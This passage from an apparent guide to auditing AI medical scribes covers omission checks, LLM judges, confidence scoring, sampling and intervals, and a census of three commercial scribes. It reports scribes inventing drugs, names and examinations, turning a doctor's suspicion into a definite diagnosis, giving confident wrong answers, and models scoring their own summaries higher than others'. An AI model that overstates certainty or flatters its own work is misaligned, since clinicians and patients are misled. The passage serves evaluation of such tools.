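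For a reader who goes through the whole note, the judge is arguably right not to flag the omission, because the information is still there. But a reader who checks only one section could miss it, since the second mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs across the full collection. Repetition is also common, with 32% of the facts in the clean notes appearing in more than one place. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, for example by asking whether the allergy is recorded under "Allergies", but they have not tested this.

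### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran both methods and the best open-question design, with the same thresholds, on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error of any kind.

| | Test notes: omission flagged | Test notes: clean flagged | Real notes: omission flagged | Real notes: no known error flagged |
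| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The higher detection rates are not very reassuring, because the methods also flagged far more of the notes with no known error. Clean test notes contain nearly everything on their lists, while real notes leave out small things throughout. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. With the single call, at least 90% of clean test notes scored exactly 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no known error did.

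Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions, because the census used a strict standard for counting errors. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them it identified a missing fact that matched the verified one, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

Lowering the cutoff for the single call from 10 to 8 brought detection to 32.2% and false alarms to 5.2%. The researchers chose that cutoff using the same notes, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. At the original cutoff, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A clinic therefore needs to set the cutoff using human-checked notes from its own scribe, and set it again when the scribe changes.

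### Evidence from medical chatbots

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini as judges of whether chatbot answers to patients' questions were complete. Their AUROC for telling incomplete answers from complete ones was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

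Adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers but mostly did not help them tell complete and incomplete answers apart. The exception was Llama in one setting, where its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. F1 scores can hide this. In one of the two collections, 77% of the answers were incomplete, so a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.87. The best F1 in that collection was 0.83, not counting a test that the researchers excluded as circular.

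Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often gave different reasons. By GPT-5 Mini's comparison, the reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Automatically fixing the gaps the judge found would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

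One of these results seems to count against listing. The judges of 540 answers used a model-written checklist for each question, and their AUROC was still 0.50–0.51. This is probably because a chatbot answer has no transcript to draw the list from. The model had to guess what a clinician would consider necessary, and a closed check against the wrong list is not much use. For clinical notes, the transcript supplies the facts, though someone still has to decide which of them matter.

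A list also misses errors that its author did not anticipate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors of 13 types, including omissions, in medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, then scored the answers with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) from three medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same, in one example despite a hundredfold dosing error. In 80.3% of reviews, clinicians judged that the planted errors would change the diagnosis or management.

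Farrow and colleagues also compared rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false answers. The best rubrics had criteria that named specific facts. Without those criteria, the AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped too, but the researchers had to specify the errors in advance, and the new criteria flagged some of the original answers.

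Not every study finds omissions harder to detect. Fox and colleagues mention a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues in which F1 scores were higher for omissions. F1 tends to be higher for more common errors, so the difference may reflect how often each type occurred. DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with people on missing content 89% of the time, but in their own test the same model was close to chance. Agreement can be high simply because most answers are complete.

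### What physicians catch

Physicians also miss many omissions, though perhaps at no higher rate than other errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and according to Fox and colleagues, the physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. The two automatic methods had similar rates, 24.6% and 36.9%, but the tasks were different and the physicians did not have the source document to check against.

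Having the source seems to help. Fox and colleagues cite a figure of 50.4% for clinicians who could read the source next to the summary. They also cite a study in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the missing words in reports, but missing words are easier to spot because they often leave a broken sentence. Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice that a fact is missing from one section when it appears in another.

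Human review may seem effective overall but still miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, which together contained six omissions and one invention. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never got. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the six missing items 58% of the time. The auditors infer from this that the items were not very important. The 58% figure also means that a physician's own notes don't reliably show whether that physician would notice an omission in a draft.

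*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that judges handle routine checks and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts. This is sensible for errors that a judge can detect, but an omission may not make the judge uncertain. In the planted-error test, the single call did not flag 63% of the notes with an omission, and the pipeline did not flag 75% of them. A clinic that reviewed only the flagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

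A person should therefore check the few items that could cause serious harm in every note, flagged or not, with the transcript to hand. A closed question will probably help people as well. A doctor who must confirm the patient's allergy status before signing is more likely to notice the missing penicillin allergy than one who reads the note and asks whether it seems complete.

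## How to tell whether the model was certain

After a checker finds that the woman's note omits her allergy, the clinic still needs to know how confident the scribe was. To find out, it must decide what the confidence should refer to and then choose a way to measure it.

### Three questions about one note

Suppose the silent note reads: "Cough and fever for nine days. Chest examined. Bacterial chest infection. Doxycycline prescribed. Return in a week if no better." The clinic can ask the model about one statement, about completeness or about the whole note. These invented answers show how the three can differ:

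| Question to the model | Confidence | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the transcript support "Doxycycline prescribed"? | 0.99 | Yes |
| Does the note contain every critical item from the transcript? | 0.70 | No |
| Is the whole note free of false statements and critical omissions? | 0.65 | No |

At τ = 0.9, this note is not a high-confidence error, because the model's confidence in the whole note was only 0.65. A clinic that had asked only about single statements would have recorded 0.99 and could easily count the note as a high-confidence error. It is best to ask all three questions separately. The HCER for notes should use the answer about the whole note, and the answer about completeness can support a separate rate for omissions.

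The answers should also be consistent with each other. A note can't be right as a whole if it lacks a critical item, so the model's confidence in the whole note should never exceed its confidence that the note is complete. If a model reports 0.95 for the whole note and 0.70 for completeness, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

The completeness question is probably the hardest for a model to answer well. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that finding a missing item is the same problem as writing the full list. A model that overlooked the allergy while writing the note may therefore overlook it again when asked whether the note is complete. Models may also overrate their own work. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) scored summaries by the share of an article's claims that they preserved, and models gave their own summaries higher scores than other models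 did. As with the fact lists for clinical notes, the scores also depended on the length of the claim list, which averaged 22.44 claims per article for GPT-4o and 13.95 for Gemma-27b.

This bias is a good reason not to rely on the writing model to find its own omissions. It is less of a problem for the HCER, which is meant to record how confident the model was, whether or not that confidence was justified. Neither paper tested whether a model's confidence in its own completeness is calibrated, and nobody seems to have tested this for clinical notes.

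Closed questions can help with omissions too. For each critical item on the list of needed content, the clinic can ask the model whether the consultation established it and how confident it is in that answer. If the model answers "No allergy was discussed, 0.95", the clinic has a confidence to record for the omission. The question may also lead the model to report an allergy it had left out, so the clinic should save the original note first and count errors in that version.

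### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence with its answer. Another is to show the model its answer in a second request and ask for the probability that the answer is right, often written P(True). Self-reports are easy to collect and work with closed models, but they may not reflect how reliable the answer is.

The confidence that a model states with its answers can be a good guide to whether they are correct. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one because its answer was disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, meaning that correct answers nearly always had higher scores than wrong ones. These figures are imprecise because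 DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. Automatic marking had also counted seven right answers as wrong, and each could have passed for a confident error if the researchers had not corrected it.

The wording of the question affects P(True). Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for P(True) again, once as a probability of being right from 0 to 100 and once as a probability of being wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A clinic should therefore keep the wording fixed and publish it with the rate.

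Results on medical questions are much worse, at least for older models. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions (655 exam questions and two rewordings of each). Mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest gap in the results table is 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B (the abstract gives 5.4, for GPT-4o). Qwen2-7B's mean confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

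Confidence also did not indicate which model to choose. GPT-4o got 73.8% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B got 46% right with a mean confidence of 75.5%.

Meyer and colleagues tested newer models, but trivia may also be easier to judge than medicine. Newer models don't always give useful confidence scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or above in the financial-document test described earlier.

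### When nearly every score is high

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of clustering. The researchers generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports, such as where exactly a finding is. Three models, all since replaced, answered each question once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the answers were accurate and complete, and agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

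| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grok (v4-0709) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common confidence | 9, on 84.0% of answers | 9, on 70.9% | 10, on 69.2% |
| Inadequate answers | 16.1% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Inadequate with confidence of 8 or more | 16.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Serious errors with confidence of 8 or more | 106 of 113 | 16 of 26 | 7 of 7 |

The third row, the HCER at a threshold of 8, is almost the same as the overall error rate in the row above because nearly every answer had a confidence score of at least 8. The highest correlation between confidence and quality for any of the models was 0.124.

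Raising the threshold helps only if the model uses the top of the scale selectively. Grok gave 2,768 of its 4,000 answers a score of 10, and 114 of those (4.1%) were inadequate. About 7% of its other answers were inadequate, calculated from the published rates. A threshold of 10 would lower Grok's HCER from 5.0% to 2.9%, but the remaining 31% of answers would need review. For GPT-4o mini, the same threshold would send at least 84% of answers to review, and no threshold can separate those answers because they all have the same score.

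Low confidence scores can be useful even when they are rare, and a correlation can hide this. The published rates imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only about 3% of its answers a confidence below 8, yet these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Reviewing that 3% would take little work and catch over a third of the serious errors, although 26 is a small sample.

In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check 21,041 articles against a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain, and label its confidence in each judgement as low, medium or high. Of the 886,788 judgements, 90.8% were high-confidence and none were low. The medium label was still informative, because judgements with that label had an F1 score of 0.31, compared with 0.95 for high-confidence judgements.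 The researchers dropped the medium-confidence judgements from their analysis.

That filter did not solve a problem with omissions. Some checklist items cover events that may never happen, such as a change to the trial's methods or a decision to stop it early. When an article didn't mention such an event, the model often marked this as a reporting failure, although there may have been nothing to report. The researchers had to exclude four items for this reason. A model that checks clinical notes could make the same mistake with smoking status if nobody had asked about it.

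*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models and found even more concentrated scores. The models looked for planted contradictions in cancer scan reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. No rating was below 3, and over 99% were 4 or 5. Accuracy generally rose with the rating, so the ratings gave some indication of which answers were more likely to be correct.

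### Token probabilities

Software can also compute confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial products don't provide these probabilities.

The average, minimum or product of the token probabilities can serve as a single score for a statement. Suppose the model wrote "No known drug allergies" with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, treating each word as one token. The average is 0.88, the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.56. With a threshold of τ = 0.8, the statement counts as certain by the average but not by the other two. The product shrinks as a statement gets longer, so it penalises long statements.

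A low probability may reflect a choice between wordings rather than doubt about the facts. The first word of "No known drug allergies" may have scored only 0.60 because the model could equally well have begun with "Allergies: none". The phrase is also so common that its last words are nearly certain once the first ones are written, whatever the patient said, so their high probability doesn't show that the model was certain about the allergies.

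Average token confidence can also fail to rise when accuracy improves. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral Nemo to find listed symptoms and other features in notes by medical students. They averaged the token probabilities for each feature, adjusted the result for length and added random noise to keep the scores from bunching together. During training, F1, their measure of extraction accuracy, rose from 0.819 to 0.986, but mean confidence stayed at 0.84. The model became underconfident, and its ECE worsened from 0.060 to 0.147. The researchers suggest that their training method, which penalised confident errors, may have been too restrictive.

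For features with a confidence of 0.9 or more, F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.98. A clinic that kept its confidence threshold τ at 0.9 through a similar update would be applying a very different standard afterwards.

In long documents, evaluators also have to decide how much text each confidence score should cover. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that confidence ranked whole lines fairly well but was often close to chance for the smallest units, where AUROCs were mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks and units were different, but they are a reason to test a scoring method on actual notes before choosing the unit.

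Asking a model for its confidence in each claim doesn't guarantee that false claims stand out. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five biographical claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. The mean confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. Five claims in total were contradicted, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90.

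### Agreement among repeated drafts

A third method is to run the same request several times and see whether the answers agree. It works without access to token probabilities, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds to that.

The comparison should be by meaning, because "No known drug allergies" and "Allergies: none" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. In its simplest form, if a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

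H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the scribe's model drafts the woman's note ten times. Six drafts record the penicillin allergy and four have no allergy line. If the four drafts without the line count as a separate group, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. This would be a strong sign of uncertainty about the allergy line. Repeated drafting can therefore provide evidence about omissions that the token probabilities of a single note cannot, although this use needs testing.

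H is 0 whether all ten drafts omit the allergy or all ten record it, so agreement shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right. Meyer and colleagues tested a simple version with three extra answers to each trivia question. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The AUROC for agreement was 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, much lower than for the self-reported scores. More samples might have improved this, since three extra answers allow only four possible scores.

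To estimate confidence in a whole note, one can split the draft into claims, check how many of the other drafts support each claim, and combine the scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that testing directly whether a response supports a claim worked at least as well as more complicated scoring methods. To cover omissions, one also has to check whether the draft that the clinic wants to use supports the claims in the other drafts.

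### Hedges and flat statements

Many commercial AI scribes give a clinic a finished note without a confidence score. The clinic can still label each statement in the note as hedged, unhedged or explicitly certain. This takes little effort and reflects what the next reader will see, but it measures how certain the text sounds, which may be only weakly related to the probabilities the model assigned.

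In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured hedging with a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers marked 386 of them as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral, with a kappa of 0.72. The researchers then compared 62,811 sections of drafts from two AI scribes with the versions that clinicians signed. Among the sentences they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

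This suggests that the drafts often sounded too certain for the clinicians who signed them. It doesn't show that the drafts were wrong, since a clinician may add a hedge because of later information or for legal protection.

A word list also counts many words that aren't hedges. Several of the most common substitutions in the study involved "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt. Using a language model to find the hedges does not fully solve this. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a model that extracted hedging phrases from X-ray reports for about $1. Some of the phrases described when a finding began, its size or its severity. The researchers also removed "difficult to assess" because it reflected image quality more than doubt about the finding.

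Clinical notes are mostly flat statements, so counting all of them as certain would again bring the HCER close to the overall error rate. A clinic that has only the wording should publish separate counts for flat and explicitly certain errors, and should not convert the wording into a confidence score such as 0.9.

### When "I think" becomes a diagnosis

The doctor only suspected that the woman had a bacterial infection, but the note above records "Bacterial chest infection" as fact. This is hardened uncertainty, where a possibility in the source becomes definite in the output. It is an error of commission even if tests later confirm the infection, because the note misrepresents what the doctor knew at the time. The next doctor might see no reason to consider other causes.

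It also shows why the question about confidence needs careful wording. The model might output 0.7 when asked "How likely is it that she has a bacterial infection?" It should output a low number when asked "How likely is it that the transcript supports this line as written?", because the doctor never made a definite diagnosis. The second question is the right one for a scribe. A good note can include "possible bacterial infection" with a confidence of 0.99, because the transcript clearly shows that the doctor was unsure.

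Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how well models keep such distinctions. They collected 9,184 hedged or negated findings from 1,200 clinical documents and sorted them into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("cannot exclude")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- mentioned only as something to check ("rule out")

Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) summarised clinical documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five findings into definite statements. An instruction to preserve hedges did not fully prevent this. The true rates may differ somewhat, because the software that labelled the findings was right on only 82% of the 891 that were checked.

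Later evidence is more reassuring. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) planted tentative diagnoses in the hospital records of 300 patients and had newer open-weight models summarise each stay. Their main model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. It almost always presented them as possibilities, and stated them as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

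The difference may be due to better models, but the tests also differed. Liu and colleagues planted one clearly unresolved diagnosis at a time, while Du and colleagues covered expressions of uncertainty ranging from "likely" to a question mark. The summaries also left out most of the planted diagnoses. That was often right for diagnoses that didn't belong in the record, but it would be an omission if a doctor had really been unsure.

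Scribes overstate the certainty of plans as well as diagnoses. In their census of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded an ECG as done when staff still had to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Their strict reviewers confirmed only 25 of 552 suspected cases in which a scribe had turned a plan or possibility into a definite statement. The share is low partly because people often disagree about how firm a spoken remark was. To check a scribe for this error, a clinic can list each uncertain finding in the transcript with its level of certainty, as Du and colleagues did, and compare that with the level in the note.

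### Why 0.9 is not a common standard

The same threshold can select very different outputs depending on how confidence is measured. Of DeepSeek's trivia answers, 90.9% were correct, but P(True) averaged only 0.776. The confidence written with the same answers was much better calibrated. When confidence is measured by agreement among three extra answers, the only possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.99 select the same outputs. A self-rating of 9 out of 10 may not be a probability unless the question defined it as one.

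A fairer way to compare two scribes is to choose a threshold for each that leaves the same share of notes unreviewed, say 80%, and then compare the errors in the unreviewed notes. A threshold can't always do this when many notes have the same score. If a scribe gives 95% of its notes the same top score, any threshold will leave either none of its notes or at least 95% of them unreviewed. To leave 80% unreviewed, the clinic would have to pick notes from that group at random.

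## How to count the errors and state the uncertainty

A clinic can calculate its scribe's high-confidence error rate with simple arithmetic once it has a list of needed content, a way to find omissions and a confidence score for every note. But the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, and a few hundred notes leave more uncertainty than most people expect.

### The audit in order

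1. Write down the rules before anyone sees the results. They should specify the unit (here, one draft note), the needed content, the threshold τ, how serious an error must be to count, and the exact instructions to reviewers. Someone who picks τ afterwards can pick the value that makes the scribe look best.
2. Save each draft before the clinician edits it, with its confidence score, its date and the product version. The companies in the census of scribes described below gave no version numbers, so the researchers could only date the notes.
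3. Draw notes at random from every confidence level, including those below τ, and record each note's chance of selection.
4. Remove the confidence scores and any automatic flags, shuffle the notes, and give reviewers the transcripts. A reviewer who sees a confidence of 0.99 may read less carefully and so miss the errors that the audit is meant to count.
5. Have two people review each note separately and a third settle disagreements. Mix in some notes with planted errors, and some false accusations against good notes, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.
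6. Match the verdicts to the confidence scores, and report all three rates (the HCER, the conditional error rate and the confident share of errors) with the counts behind them. Report omissions and commissions separately.

The fifth step matters most when errors are rare. If 1% of notes contain errors, and reviewers miss a third of those but wrongly fault 2% of the good notes, they will report an error rate of about 2.6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that such mistakes also carry over to any LLM judge tested against the reviewers' verdicts, because the test measures agreement with the reviewers rather than correctness. A correction exists if the reviewers' error rates are known and the judge's mistakes are independent of theirs. For omissions, that independence is doubtful, since a model may well overlook the same facts a person does.

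### Sampling across confidence levels

Suppose a scribe writes 5,000 notes in a month, 4,000 of them with a confidence of at least 0.9, the clinic's threshold τ. The clinic audits 200 of those 4,000 notes and 200 of the remaining 1,000.

| Confidence | Notes written | Notes audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in all notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or above | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 200 |
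| Below 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 200 |

The HCER is 200/5,000, or 4%. The conditional error rate is 5%, and the confident share of errors is 200/400, or 50%. If the clinic pooled the 400 audited notes without scaling up, the HCER would be 10/400, or 2.5%, and the confident share would be 10/50, or 20%. Both are too low because a low-confidence note was four times as likely to be picked as a high-confidence one. This is why *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities.

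A clinic that wants only the HCER and the conditional rate can use all 400 reviews on high-confidence notes, since its software already records what share of notes reach τ. It also needs to review low-confidence notes to work out the confident share and to learn whether the confidence score separates good notes from bad ones.

### The census of three AI scribes

The census by Fox and colleagues is the largest audit of this kind so far. It has no confidence scores, so it measures the overall error rate, but the researchers are unusually open about how they counted errors.

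Of the 142 consultations, 57 were the British recordings in PriMock57 and 45 were American visits from ACI-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the commercial scribes listened to audio and produced one note per consultation. The third, Scribe A, received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. Two of the products were each missing one consultation, which left 565 notes.

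Claude Opus 5 then searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute each of these, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. The 618 that remained were in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error (95% interval 27.0–35.6%). Different searches often found the same error, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

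| Largest groups of failures | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
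| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Invented examinations | 42 | 13 | A note on a telephone call listed physical examination findings |

All 53 missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, in both of its formats, so the cause is probably a flaw in how that product lays out a note. The test itself may have caused some of the invented names and dates, because the scribes had no patient record to take them from. Without these two groups of errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

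The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but the researchers advise against ranking the products because Scribe A did not have to transcribe any audio, and the order of B and C reverses when invented names and dates are excluded. The overall share of 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 18.3% for the researchers' own scripts with planted difficulties, which lowered the average.

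Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, who co-wrote the study, agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. In total, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Either nearly all the items were real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any claimed error they are shown. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the samples contained no deliberately false claims of error.

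The rate could also be too low. Nobody audited the 7,780 possible errors that Claude Opus 5 set aside as unimportant, and all twelve searches presumably missed some errors. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They say the census used none of the company's commercial products, and they have published the prompts, the verdicts and the evidence from the transcripts. The searching and checking cost about $530, or just under a dollar per note.

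### How the review instruction changes the count

In the experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 1,295 of the possible errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one, with everything else unchanged. This comparison provides the main lesson for anyone measuring an error rate. The stored verdicts also show how much the choice of model mattered.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Omissions, share of confirmed errors |
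| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction had by far the largest effect, but changing the model still doubled the share of notes with an error. Using a panel of models instead of Claude Opus 5 alone made almost no difference. The panel mostly reproduced the judgement of its strictest member, so here it did not provide the more objective count a clinic might expect.

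The lenient review also kept every error that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more, so the two reviews agree on the clearest errors but use different thresholds for what counts as an error. For some kinds of error, the count depends almost entirely on that threshold. For example, the panel confirmed 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

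The share of bad notes depends on what people decide makes a note bad, so neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true figure. An HCER depends on the same kind of decision, so a published rate should come with the review instruction. A clinic that wants to know whether its scribe has improved should keep the instruction and the reviewing model fixed. It should also review some notes twice, since Fox and colleagues ran their panel only once and don't know how much its verdicts vary between runs.

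### Comparing omission counts

In the census, 143 of the 618 verified findings (23.1%) were omissions. Other audits report much higher shares. Fox and colleagues cite 54% and 83% for two products tested by Biro and colleagues, 76.3% in a study of five platforms by Anderson and colleagues, and 86.3% for notes that Kernberg and colleagues generated with ChatGPT-4.

The method explains much of the gap, though the scribes in the census may also have been better at including everything. The strict panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The panel could easily verify an invention by checking the transcript, but someone could argue that the note didn't need a missing fact, and the panel was told to reject anything arguable. If it had confirmed suspected omissions as often as inventions, omissions would have been the largest category.

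A share of errors is also a poor way to compare scribes because it depends on how many other errors they made. If the scribes in the census had not invented any names, sexes or dates, the omission share of their errors would have risen to as much as 30% with the same number of omissions.

The share of notes with an omission doesn't have this problem. It was 15.4% in the census (interval 12.0–19.0%), close to the 18% that physicians reported in the Davis pilot. This agreement doesn't validate either figure. Both are probably low, because the physicians were relying on memory and the models were applying a strict standard.

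### Intervals for small counts

Even with perfect reviewers, a sample gives only an approximate rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The simplest version is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of outputs. This formula works badly when errors are few. For 2 errors in 60 outputs, the interval would start below zero.

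The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Applied to the 60-case legal test by John and colleagues, it gives:

| System | High-confidence errors | HCER | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | 19 of 60 | 31.7% | 21–44% |
| Perplexity | 9 of 60 | 15.0% | 8–26% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 3–16% |

The test shows that Meta AI did worse than ChatGPT, but not that Perplexity did. Since all the systems answered the same cases, the fair comparison between two systems uses only the cases where one made a high-confidence error and the other did not. Perplexity made five more of these errors than ChatGPT. The evidence against Perplexity would be strongest if it also made high-confidence errors on all four cases where ChatGPT did, leaving five cases where only Perplexity made one. But if the two systems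 were equally likely to make such errors, each of those five cases would be like a coin toss, and five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. That is too often to rule out chance by the usual standard of one in 20.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the 60 cases are a random sample of some larger set, but John and colleagues chose the cases and picked ten of them to be difficult. No interval calculated from these cases can show how the systems would perform on the questions that lawyers really ask.

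A clinic that finds no high-confidence errors in 300 independent notes can say only that the rate is probably below about 1%, not that it is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 notes is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes gives the approximate upper limit. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000 notes without an error.

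Measuring a rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 450 notes, and to within 1 point roughly 1,800. Fox and colleagues got an interval of 20.5–36.6% from 115 notes, and warned that a sample of that size could not distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%, a clinic would need about 350 notes from each scribe.

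### Notes that are not independent

These sample sizes assume that each note provides independent evidence. But two notes on the same consultation share a recording, and 30 notes from one doctor share that doctor's accent, microphone and habits. If one of these causes the scribe to make errors, the errors will cluster.

In one of the census's extreme examples, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and then immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. The searches produced 11 verified findings from this, but they amount to about two distinct errors and provide very little evidence of how often scribes ignore a correction.

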